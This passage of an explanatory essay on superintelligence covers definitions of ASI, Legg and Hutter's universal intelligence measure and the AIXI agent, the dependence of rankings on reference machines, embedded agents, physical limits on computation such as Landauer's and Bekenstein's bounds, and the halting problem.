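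Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction, accept Kelly's premise but reject his conclusion. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they agree that neither intelligence in general nor animal intelligence is a single quantity, but point out that humans still far exceed chimpanzees. Similarly, a box has a length, a width and a height, so two boxes may have no obvious order, but a shipping container is larger than a shoebox in every dimension. "Smarter than humans" has a clear meaning if a system is better at everything people do, and a useful one if it is better at nearly everything that matters. Squirrels' advantage with acorns, for example, gives them no power over humans.

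This answers the charge of meaninglessness, but we can't infer from the chimpanzee comparison whether anyone will build such a system. Kelly thinks nobody will, because engineers face trade-offs and a general-purpose machine cannot match specialised ones at everything. Even if he is right about the trade-offs, his conclusion doesn't follow, because a general machine could be worse than Stockfish at chess and worse than AlphaFold at predicting protein structures, and still be better than any person at both.

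Kelly also wrote that no measure showed AI improving exponentially. METR's time horizons have since shown exponential improvement, at least on tasks that a computer can check. His observation that no single machine beats an average person at everything still holds in December 2026, as the robot test alone shows.

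## How is intelligence above the human level defined, and does the scale have a top?

Human percentiles stop at the best person. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues use a continuous scale that goes further, and mark three points on it:

- AGI performs at about the median human level.
- ASI outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks that matter to people.
- Universal AI is the theoretical maximum, a mathematical agent called AIXI that no computer can run.

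A system slightly better than the best individual at everything would reach the top of DeepMind's Levels of AGI but could still fall short of ASI in this sense.

### Tens of thousands of experts with 2010 technology

Genewein and colleagues say that an ASI must, at minimum, reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and must be around ten times faster or more. For a group of 30,000 experts, this means beating 300,000 person-years of work in about a year. Millions of copies of one model working in parallel can count as a single ASI.

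The definition specifies 2010 technology because a bar set at "what people can do" rises as their tools improve. The same happens with the Levels of AGI when the comparison group uses AI. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and giving it the task, so no system could ever count as superhuman. Genewein and colleagues think that ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to build one.

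Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people. A system that solves 70% of a set of research problems alone and 85% with help from a thousand researchers would not qualify, even if the researchers could solve only 5% without it. They rejected this definition partly because it could be much harder to meet than their own, if people can keep adding something to an AI's work long after it has overtaken them. They also think the definition could mislead, because even if people could add nothing to an ASI's thinking, they would still be needed to use it to produce things that people find worthwhile.

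Nobody can test a system against the 2010 bar directly, because that would mean employing tens of thousands of experts for a decade without any newer tools. We have to judge what such a group would have achieved. By 2010 mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 151 years, but tens of thousands of them had never worked on it together. We therefore can't be sure that even the 2026 proof meets the bar on that problem, and an ASI would have to meet it on virtually all problems. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that people might not recognise an ASI, especially if they gave it only mundane tasks.

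*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to tying the scale to human performance. It proposes measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, because the list of possible skills is endless. But its target, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at anything humans can do, still includes a human comparison. A scale without a human comparison needs another way to choose the tasks.

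### A score over every computable environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, 2007) proposes a measure of intelligence that includes every task a computer could simulate. It starts from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the cycle repeats. Because the environment supplies the reward, it includes the goal as well as the rules of the world. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a reward if it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

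The agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of how well it does everywhere:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, which is at most 1. The sum covers all computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a program could calculate.

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A typical random string of the same length has a complexity of about a trillion bits because the program has to contain the string itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a complexity of 10 bits gives a weight of about one in a thousand, and 20 bits gives about one in a million.

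Some weighting is unavoidable, since infinitely many environments cannot all have the same positive weight in a finite sum. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On a test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits all four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. People who answer 10 are using Occam's razor, and Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards agents for doing the same. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Favouring simple environments is indeed an assumption about which worlds matter, and it does not follow from the idea of achieving goals.

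The computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which actions have earned rewards, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it gains a little in a huge number of environments. Legg and Hutter could not say where a human would fall. Genewein and colleagues don't place AGI or ASI at particular scores either. They use the measure only to give the idea of a continuum some mathematical grounding.

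### The agent at the top

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the agent with the highest possible universal intelligence. It works in three steps:

1. It starts with a list of all computable environments and gives each one a probability in proportion to 2^(−K).
2. After each observation, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Environments that made the observation likely gain probability, and those that made it unlikely lose it.
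3. It considers every possible course of future actions and observations, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all the environments still on the list.

Suppose the program for the long formula above is 20 bits longer than the program for "add 2 each time". After 2, 4, 6, 8, AIXI assigns the simple rule about a million times the probability of the formula. If the next number is 58, the simple rule's probability falls to zero and the formula becomes a serious candidate.

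AIXI works through every possible future, as Shannon's algorithm for perfect chess does, but it averages over what the environment might do instead of assuming an opponent's best reply. It doesn't need a separate rule for when to explore, because the expected value of an unfamiliar action already includes the later rewards from what it might reveal.

AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence by definition, because universal intelligence is expected reward averaged over environments with the weights 2^(−K), and Hutter defined AIXI as the agent that maximises that average. It isn't the best agent in every environment, though. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Saying yes wins the note, so after a dozen rounds a sensible player says yes every time. But the player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot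 anyone who says yes in round 13. A player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. AIXI would probably die in this environment, but it does better on average than an agent that ignores evidence.

AIXI is also a method of learning, and a language model has already been trained on much of the internet. Genewein and colleagues point out that a fair comparison would therefore use an AIXI that has seen the same training data. A more specialised method might still score higher on a particular set of benchmarks, but AIXI would eventually overtake it as the set became broader.

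### Why no computer can run AIXI

AIXI needs the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment, which no program can calculate in general. If one could, we could write a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity above a million bits. This second program might be only 10,000 bits long. Since it prints the string, the string's complexity would be at most 10,000 bits, which contradicts its being above a million. If the program for calculating complexity were longer than a million bits, we could use a larger number and reach the same contradiction.

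Some quantities that no program can calculate are still "limit computable", meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that approach the right answer, though nobody can tell how close the latest guess is. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, explain that this is the most difficult class that an ordinary computer can approach. Exact AIXI may be harder still, according to Wyeth and Hutter's *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Researchers have built computable approximations of AIXI, but these remain impractical.

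Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, nevertheless prove that computable agents can come as close to the top score as we like. They use a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less. If each step counts 5% less than the one before, everything after step 90 makes up less than 1% of the total weight. A program could therefore get within 0.01 of AIXI's score by looking up AIXI's first 90 actions in a table and acting arbitrarily after that. With only two possible observations per step, the table would have about 10^27 entries, which is a finite number, so such a program exists. But nobody has a general method for filling in the table, because that would require knowing what AIXI does.

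The top score is also below 1, the maximum reward, because one of the computable environments gives no reward no matter what the agent does.

### How the choice of machine reverses a ranking

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so to define K we have to choose a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Any such machine can imitate any other with the help of a translation program, so switching machines changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits, but even a single bit can be enough to reverse a ranking.

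Suppose there are only three environments. Agent A does very well in the first and badly in the other two, while agent B is mediocre in the first and excellent in the rest. The table gives the complexity of each environment on two reference machines, U and W.

| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | K on U (weight) | K on W (weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2 (0.25) | 1 (0.5) |
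| 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 (0.125) | 4 (0.0625) |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5 (0.03125) | 5 (0.03125) |

On machine U, the scores are:

A: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.2 + 0.03125 × 0.1 = 0.253  
B: 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.03125 × 0.9 = 0.266

On machine W, they are:

A: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.0625 × 0.2 + 0.03125 × 0.1 = 0.466  
B: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.0625 × 0.9 + 0.03125 × 0.9 = 0.334

Agent B is more intelligent when measured with reference machine U, and agent A is more intelligent when measured with W, although neither agent has changed. Universal intelligence therefore doesn't rank agents in a fixed order until someone chooses the machine, whereas converting Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes which of two rooms is warmer. In the table, switching machines changed each environment's complexity by at most one bit, which can at most double or halve its weight. A difference of 100 bits, about the length of a dozen characters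 of text, could change a weight by a factor of about 10^30.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter showed how large the effect can be when the machine is not a natural choice.

The construction starts with any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing. It then defines an environment that acts normally as long as the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once the agent does anything else. Finally, it uses a reference machine that makes this environment very simple, so that AIXI gives it a probability of, say, 99%. Suppose doing nothing normally earns 0.2 and the best plan earns 0.9. Doing nothing still earns 0.2, but AIXI now values the best plan at only 1% of 0.9, or 0.009, so it does nothing. It also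 never learns that it would not be punished for acting, because the punishing environment and the normal one look the same to an agent that does nothing.

Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. They conclude that an AIXI built on such a machine can score almost as low as possible when we measure it on an ordinary one. They also conclude that for any computable agent, including one that does nothing, there is a machine on which it scores almost as high as possible. AIXI still gets the highest score on its own machine, but that means little if almost any program can come close to the highest score on some machine. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a prior that stops a computable variant of AIXI from taking any action.

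A bad starting assumption does less harm to prediction than to action. A program that only predicts the next symbol sees the right answer whatever it guessed, so the assumption causes a limited number of mistakes. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) extends the guarantee for prediction to trained predictors that only approximate the ideal, but the constants can be large. If two machines differ by up to *c* bits, the bound multiplies the approximation error by 4^*c*, or about a million when *c* is 10. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) also notes that ideal predictors based on different machines may make different predictions.

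Forbidding strange machines would require a neutral definition of "strange", which nobody has found. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable solution. We could require a short translation program to and from some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard. Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than AIXI does. Tor Lattimore designed an agent whose average performance approaches the best possible whatever the machine, but it has to try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also satisfy the criterion by getting caught in a trap, because even the best possible performance is poor once there is no way out. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, and leave open what a good standard of optimality would be.

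### Do all possible worlds matter?

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the objection that an average over all computable environments may be the wrong measure, because people want AI that is useful in this world and most of those environments have nothing to do with it. The weights make the problem worse. If the shortest description of some area of medicine takes 100 bits, going from useless to perfect in that environment raises an agent's score by less than 10^−30.

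One defence of the measure is that skills useful in medicine, such as learning from few examples and planning ahead, should also help in many simpler environments, where an agent with a very high score would have to do well. But this argument is about general skills and gives no reason to think that the score would track the abilities people care about most.

We could restrict the sum to tasks of present or future human interest, but Genewein and colleagues warn that a strict limit would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI. A softer approach is to choose a reference machine on which human concerns have short descriptions and therefore get more weight. The freedom to choose the machine, which also allows dogmatic priors, is useful here. However, someone has to decide which concerns get the short descriptions, just as Hendrycks and colleagues had to decide how much memory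 should count in their ten-ability test. Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid that kind of decision by basing their measure on computation alone.

### An agent outside its own world

AIXI treats itself as separate from the environment. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't part of the game. A real AI runs on a computer that is part of the physical environment, and events can damage or reprogram that computer. AIXI has no hypothesis in which something in the environment changes how AIXI chooses its actions.

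AIXI, the agent at the top of the scale, has a similar problem with other agents like itself. It considers only computable environments, but AIXI is not computable, so those environments don't include a world with a second AIXI. It therefore cannot model such a world correctly.

The most direct repair is to have the agent predict its own actions the same way it predicts observations. Wyeth and Hutter proved that this can fail even in a trivial environment that returns each action as the next observation. For some sequences of actions, the repaired agent never fully learns this rule. It does learn any environment without randomness after a small correction that makes its probabilities for the next symbol add up to 1. The failure also depends on a sequence of actions chosen to cause trouble, and they don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself.

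*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further, with agents that consider whole universes containing themselves as well as their surroundings. The main difficulty is circular. If agent 1 adds agent 2's behaviour to its list of possibilities, agent 1's own best behaviour may change. Agent 2 then has to update its list, which may change agent 2's behaviour, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues prove that there is a predictor that avoids this loop, because it can reason consistently about universes in which other agents use the same predictor.

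This changes what counts as the best action. Suppose two identical agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its opponent's choice as fixed will defect, because defecting gets it 5 instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects. Its copy reasons the same way, so both get 1. An embedded agent takes its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational, since the agent's choice doesn't cause its copy's choice. The best possible agent therefore depends on a theory of rational choice as well as on a reference machine.

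The embedded agents are still idealised and start from the same kind of preference for simple universes, so the problem of choosing a machine remains. Wyeth and Hutter identify another gap in an earlier embedded version of AIXI. That version also assumes unlimited computing power, so its agent has no reason to make itself faster, and it is unclear what the theory implies about machines that improve themselves.

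## What limits do the laws of physics set on computation?

AIXI can weigh every possible future because the theory gives it unlimited computing power. A real computer is a physical object, so physics limits how little heat it can produce, how fast it can run, how much it can store and how quickly its parts can communicate.

| Limit | Formula | What it restricts | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
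| Landauer | At least *kT* ln 2 of heat per erased bit | Operations that destroy information | Reversible operations |
| Margolus-Levitin | At most 4*E*/*h* changes of state per second | Speed for a given energy | Whether the changes do anything useful |
| Bremermann | At most *Mc*²/*h* bits per second | Speed for a given mass | The machine's size and gravity |
| Bekenstein | At most 2π*RE*/(*ħc* ln 2) bits | Storage for a given radius and energy | Objects with strong gravity, or parts of a larger system |
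| Speed of light | At least *L*/*c* seconds | Communication over a distance | Work that splits into independent parts |

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature in kelvin, *h* is Planck's constant (6.63 × 10^−34 joule-seconds), *ħ* is *h*/2π and *c* is the speed of light. *E* is energy, *M* mass, *R* radius and *L* distance.

### The heat cost of erasing a bit

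In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. He pictured a bit as a particle in one of two wells, the left for 0 and the right for 1. Resetting the bit to 1 must leave the particle in the right-hand well, whichever well it started in. Without friction, the laws of mechanics also work backwards in time. If one fixed push could bring the particle from either well to the same end state, the reversed push would take it from that one state to two different ones, which is impossible. The information about where the particle started must therefore go elsewhere, such as into the random motion of nearby atoms.

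The minimum heat released by erasing a bit follows from entropy, which is Boltzmann's constant *k* times the natural logarithm of the number of microscopic states a system could be in. A random bit has twice as many possible states as a reset one, so resetting it lowers its entropy by *k* ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much, which takes *kT* ln 2 of heat at temperature *T*. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.87 × 10^−21 joules. Twenty watts of power, roughly what the human brain uses, therefore allows at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second.

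Landauer warned that his reasoning did not guarantee that any device could reach the minimum. *The ultimate physical limits to reversibility* (2016) cites a 2012 *Nature* paper in which Bérut and colleagues reported verifying the principle experimentally.

Cooling the computer lowers *T*, but on Earth it doesn't lower the total energy needed. Erasing a bit at 3 kelvin takes a hundredth as much energy as erasing it at 300 kelvin, but even a perfect refrigerator would use enough energy pumping that heat into a warm room to bring the total back to the room-temperature figure. A computer in deep space could use less total energy because it could release its heat directly into surroundings at about 2.7 kelvin.

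### How far are today's chips from the limit?

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) assumes that graphics chips training a family of language models perform 2.5 × 10^11 operations (additions or multiplications) per joule, or 4 × 10^−12 joules per operation. Newer chips are more efficient. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and draws up to 1,000 watts, which gives 4.4 × 10^−13 joules per operation.

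| Event | Energy in joules | Multiple of Landauer's minimum for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at 300 kelvin, minimum | 2.9 × 10^−21 | 1 |
| Switching a transistor, 2017 | About 10^−17 | 3,500 |
| One operation in the brain, rough estimate | 2 × 10^−15 | 700,000 |
| One operation on a B200 at peak speed | 4.4 × 10^−13 | 150 million |
| One operation in Takahashi and Hayashi's training example | 4 × 10^−12 | 1.4 billion |

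The B200 is therefore about eight orders of magnitude above the minimum for one bit. This calculation understates the gap in a working data centre because it assumes that the chip runs at its peak speed, which real programs rarely sustain, and leaves out the energy for cooling and networking. A successor ten times as efficient would still be about seven orders of magnitude above the minimum.

The comparison also overstates the chip's inefficiency, because arithmetic on 16-bit numbers usually erases more than one bit. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, estimates that an operation on *N*-bit numbers loses between *N* and *N* log *N* bits. With logarithms to base 2, that is 16 to 64 bits, which raises the minimum energy to between 4.6 × 10^−20 and 1.8 × 10^−19 joules and shrinks the gap to a factor of 2 million to 10 million.

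Takahashi also supplies the transistor figure and the estimate of 10^16 brain operations per second behind the table's third row. Nobody knows how to count the brain's operations precisely, so that row could be wrong by a large factor. One B200 operation uses as much energy as 44,000 transistor switches at the 2017 figure, because an arithmetic circuit contains many transistors and the chip also spends energy moving numbers to and from memory. Most of the gap to Landauer's limit therefore comes from how chips organise and move data, and perfect switches alone would not close it.

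### Computing without erasing

An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs, so the gate loses information, about 1.19 bits on average if the inputs are random. Landauer's limit therefore sets a minimum on the heat the gate releases. A gate whose inputs can always be worked out from its output loses no information, so the limit sets no minimum for it.

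The Toffoli gate is an example of a reversible gate. It takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two. Applying the gate again restores the original bits. Enough Toffoli gates can carry out any computation that ordinary gates can.

The difficulty is clutter. Reversible gates keep information that ordinary gates throw away, so a long program fills the memory with intermediate results. Landauer considered a similar gate in 1961 and concluded that a fully reversible machine would not be useful, partly because preparing all the blank memory it needed would bring the erasures back. His IBM colleague Charles Bennett found a way around this in 1973:

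1. Run the program with reversible gates and keep every intermediate result.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
3. Run the program backwards, which turns all the intermediate results back into blanks.

When a reversible computation finishes, only the input and the answer remain. Suppose a program has a trillion steps that would each normally destroy one bit, and it produces a 1,000-bit answer. The ordinary version must give off at least 2.9 × 10^−9 joules. The reversible version needs at least 2.9 × 10^−18 joules, to prepare 1,000 blank bits for the answer.

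This simple version takes about twice as long and needs a lot of memory. Bennett writes in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* that a reversible program need not use much more time or memory than the original. Speed is a harder problem because, in reversible devices that work in contact with their surroundings, the heat per step falls in proportion to the speed and reaches zero only when the machine stops. Running such a chip at a tenth of its speed cuts the heat per step to a tenth, so ten slow chips can do the work of one fast chip with a tenth of the heat. But this takes ten times as much hardware, and a task that must proceed one step at a time still takes ten times as long.

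Correcting errors also brings back some of the energy loss. The physicist Seth Lloyd points out in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that a computer has to expel every error it corrects, which dissipates at least *kT* ln 2 of energy per bit.

Researchers still disagree about the theory, and much of the disagreement concerns Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that observes and sorts gas molecules, apparently creating order without using energy. Bennett holds that the demon can observe without producing heat but must produce it when it clears its memory. *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) attributes the heat to the observation instead. If that is right, a machine that measures its surroundings would produce heat even if it never erased anything. John Earman and John Norton object that Landauer's principle explains nothing that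 the second law of thermodynamics did not already imply. Bennett accepts that the principle is in a sense a restatement of that law, but thinks it still helps to explain why the demon fails.

### The maximum speed for a given energy

A computer can do something only if its physical state changes. *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (Margolus and Levitin, 1998) proved that a system with average energy *E* above its lowest possible energy needs at least *h*/(4*E*) seconds to reach a state completely distinguishable from its current one, where *h* is Planck's constant.

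The proof is short. A quantum state is a combination of energy levels. If level *n* has energy *Eₙ* and probability *pₙ*, the overlap between the state at the start and the state at time *t* is:

*S*(*t*) = Σ *pₙ* exp(−2π*iEₙt*/*h*)

The overlap starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the two states are completely distinguishable. For any *x* of zero or more, cos *x* is at least 1 − (2/π)(*x* + sin *x*). Applying this to every level gives:

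Re *S* ≥ 1 − 4*Et*/*h* + (2/π) Im *S*

When *S* is zero, its real and imaginary parts are both zero, so 4*Et*/*h* must be at least 1 and *t* at least *h*/4*E*.

A system that flips back and forth between two states can therefore change at most 4*E*/*h* times per second. For a long sequence of different states, the maximum is half that, 2*E*/*h*, or about 3 × 10^33 changes per second for each joule. Dividing the energy among many processors does not raise the total rate, because each processor becomes proportionally slower. Unlike Landauer's limit, this one concerns the energy the machine contains, which it need not turn into heat.

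Some systems can reach the limit exactly, but *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) proves that "faithful" states, which give every possible configuration some probability, cannot. The limit also applies to changes of any kind, including the constant changes of state among molecules in a hot gas, which compute nothing useful.

In 1962, Hans Bremermann proposed a limit based on mass. He combined *E* = *Mc*² with the quantum relation between energy and time to get *Mc*²/*h*, which is 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram. Lloyd reports criticism that Bremermann misinterpreted the quantum relation, so the Margolus-Levitin proof is a firmer basis for a limit, though the two figures are within a factor of four of each other.

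Gorelik (2009) points out in *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics* that Bremermann also ignored the processor's size. A processor that does one thing at a time cannot finish a step before a signal has crossed it. Adding mass shortens Bremermann's minimum step time, *h*/*Mc*², but it also increases the smallest size the processor can have without becoming a black hole, and so the time a signal needs to cross it. The two times are equal at a mass of about 5 × 10^−8 kilograms, where a step takes roughly 10^−43 seconds. No serial processor can therefore exceed about 10^43 steps per second, whatever its mass. A machine can exceed that total rate only by running steps in parallel.

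### The most information a region can hold

Jacob Bekenstein derived his limit on storage in 1981 from a thought experiment about black holes. A black hole's entropy is proportional to its surface area, which grows when something falls in. If someone lowers an object to the edge and drops it in with the least possible energy, the area grows by an amount that depends on the object's energy and radius. If the object contained more entropy than the black hole gained, total entropy would fall, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. The object's entropy, in units of *k*, must therefore be at most 2π*RE*/*ħc*, and dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits. A one-litre sphere with a mass of one kilogram has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, so it could hold at most 1.6 × 10^42 bits.

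In *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, Bekenstein restricts the bound to complete, isolated objects with weak gravity. Don Page described light trapped between nested metal shells, where adding shells increases the light's entropy without increasing its average energy. Bekenstein replied that the complete object includes the shells, whose mass raises the limit far above the light's entropy.

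Even for a complete object, the radius is hard to define because quantum fields have no sharp edge, as Page (2018) points out in *The Bekenstein Bound*. He gives one consistent set of definitions under which the bound fails at very low energies. Horacio Casini later found definitions of entropy and energy for which the bound is provable, but his version may not limit every kind of information. In *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, Hayden and Wang (2023) studied a sender who signals to an accelerating receiver. The bound held for ordinary bits and for qubits, their quantum equivalent. It held for "zero-bits", a weaker quantum resource, only when they restricted the sender as well as the receiver.

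### Delay across a machine

Light travels 15 centimetres in one cycle of a two-gigahertz chip. A signal takes at least a microsecond, or 2,000 cycles, to cross a data centre 300 metres wide. Engineers can reduce how often distant chips have to exchange data, but they cannot make the signals travel faster than light.

Signal delay limits how quickly a large system can make decisions that depend on all its parts. Takahashi compares this with the human brain, which takes about 100 milliseconds to respond because of its size and the speed of its nerve signals. A signal takes at least 133 milliseconds to travel along the Earth's surface to the opposite side and back. A planet-wide AI that had to exchange signals with all its parts before every decision would therefore react more slowly than a person, however fast its chips were. It could place copies of itself near events that need a quick response,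 but those copies would sometimes have to act before they could agree with the rest.

Gravity limits size more directly, though only at enormous scales. Roberts estimates in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion* that about 10^37 AI servers in one place would collapse into a black hole. Their mass would be more than ten trillion times the Earth's.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop

Lloyd combined these limits by imagining an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass is available as energy, *E* is 9 × 10^16 joules, and 4*E*/*h* gives a maximum of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

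Lloyd estimated the laptop's memory from the greatest entropy that this energy could have in a litre. He treated the contents as radiation, whose temperature would be 5.87 × 10^8 kelvin. The entropy of radiation is 4*E*/3*T*, or 2.04 × 10^8 joules per kelvin, and dividing by *k* ln 2 gives 2.1 × 10^31 bits. Bekenstein's limit for the same mass and size is about 75 billion times higher. Each bit could flip some 10^19 times per second, or about ten billion times while a signal crossed the laptop, so nearly all of the work would have to happen in parallel.

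Nobody could use such a machine. Its matter would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, and its user would have to control every particle. Lloyd calculates that it would have to make fewer than about one error in ten billion operations to avoid overheating. Even then, correcting the errors would require 4 × 10^26 watts to flow through a one-litre box, slightly more than the Sun's output. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravitational effects also lower the maximum speed by three orders of magnitude for parallel computing and nine for serial.

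Lloyd also describes a less extreme computer made of ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and changed 10^15 times per second, the computer would perform 10^40 operations per second, over 10^24 times the peak speed of a B200. But if each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the computer would give off at least 2.9 × 10^19 watts, more than 160 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so its operations would have to be almost perfectly reversible. Its memory would also be slow to read. At a trillion bits per second, reading 10^23 of its bits one after another would take over 3,000 years.

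### Why a limit on operations is not a limit on intelligence

A physical limit on operations stays the same, but what people can do with each operation changes. A computer that counted to a trillion over and over could run at the maximum speed without learning anything. Better algorithms can get the same result from far fewer operations. Genewein and colleagues report that the operations needed to match AlexNet fell threefold each year, a rate that would reduce them by a factor of about 59,000 in a decade.

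Takahashi and Hayashi therefore measure what an agent gains from its energy in terms of learning and control. Learning is the number of new bits of structure about its environment that the agent retains. An agent that works out which of 1,024 equally likely rules governs a game has learned 10 bits, however many moves it had to watch. Control is how many distinguishable outcomes the agent's actions can reliably produce. Eight such outcomes correspond to 3 bits. An agent that observes well but cannot act would score well on learning and zero on control.

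Under Landauer's limit, an agent that keeps reusing its memory can learn at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule at room temperature. An agent with an endless supply of blank memory could instead copy information into it reversibly with almost no heat, but only because someone else had already spent the energy to prepare that memory.

Takahashi and Hayashi compare this benchmark with two language models from the Pythia family, which have 410 million and one billion parameters and were trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The larger model predicts a test text better, saving 0.45 bits per token, or 4.5 × 10^8 bits over a billion tokens. Training it took about 4.4 × 10^9 joules more, so it saved about 0.1 bits per extra joule. That is more than 21 orders of magnitude below the Landauer benchmark. About nine of those orders of magnitude come from the energy used per operation, compared with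 the minimum for one bit. The other 12 come from the training method, which used about 2.4 trillion extra operations for every bit saved. The number of bits saved per joule depends on the length of the test, since ten times as many tokens would give ten times as many bits. Prediction is also only a proxy for knowledge of the environment, and neither measure guarantees that an agent will achieve its goals.

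*Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (Özkural, 2015) tries to derive a limit on learning from a limit on operations. A learner that searches blindly for the program behind its observations needs up to about 2^(*H*+1) trials to find a program of *H* bits, since each extra bit doubles the search. Lloyd has estimated that the universe may have performed no more than 10^120 operations so far. If each trial takes one operation, *H* can be at most about 398 bits, roughly 50 characters of text. But this limit applies to blind search, and Özkural concludes that learning step by step is essential. If a learner could find two 200-bit halves of a 400-bit program separately, it would need about 6 × 10^60 trials instead of 5 × 10^120.

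## What is computable in principle but out of reach in practice?

Many useful problems are hard in the same way as a blind search for a 400-bit program. An algorithm for them exists, but as the problem gets larger, it soon needs more steps than any buildable computer could run. Other problems have no algorithm that solves them.

### Why no program can decide halting

A modern version of Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can solve the halting problem has four steps:

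1. Suppose someone has written a program H that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly answers "stops" or "runs forever".
2. We use H to write another program, D. Given a program *p*, D runs H to find out what *p* does when its input is its own text.
3. D then does the opposite. If H's answer is "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", D stops.
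4. We run D on its own text. If H answers that D stops, D runs forever, and if H answers that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so no such program exists.

The proof holds however fast or clever H is, so it applies to an ASI as much as to a laptop. The computer scientist Toby Walsh used this to argue against runaway machine intelligence, since better performance never makes an undecidable problem decidable. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, accepts the mathematics but replies that a superintelligence doesn't need to solve such problems, because there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. People can't solve the halting problem either, so it gives them no advantage over machines.

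We can often work out whether a particular program will ever stop. For example, we could write a program that checks whole numbers one by one for a violation of an inequality equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and stops if it finds one. Nobody knew whether that program would ever stop until November 2026, when the proof of the hypothesis established that it runs forever.

### P, NP and the worst case

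The running time of an algorithm depends on the size of its input, which computer scientists write as *n*. They usually study the worst case, which is the longest time the algorithm takes on any input of size *n*.

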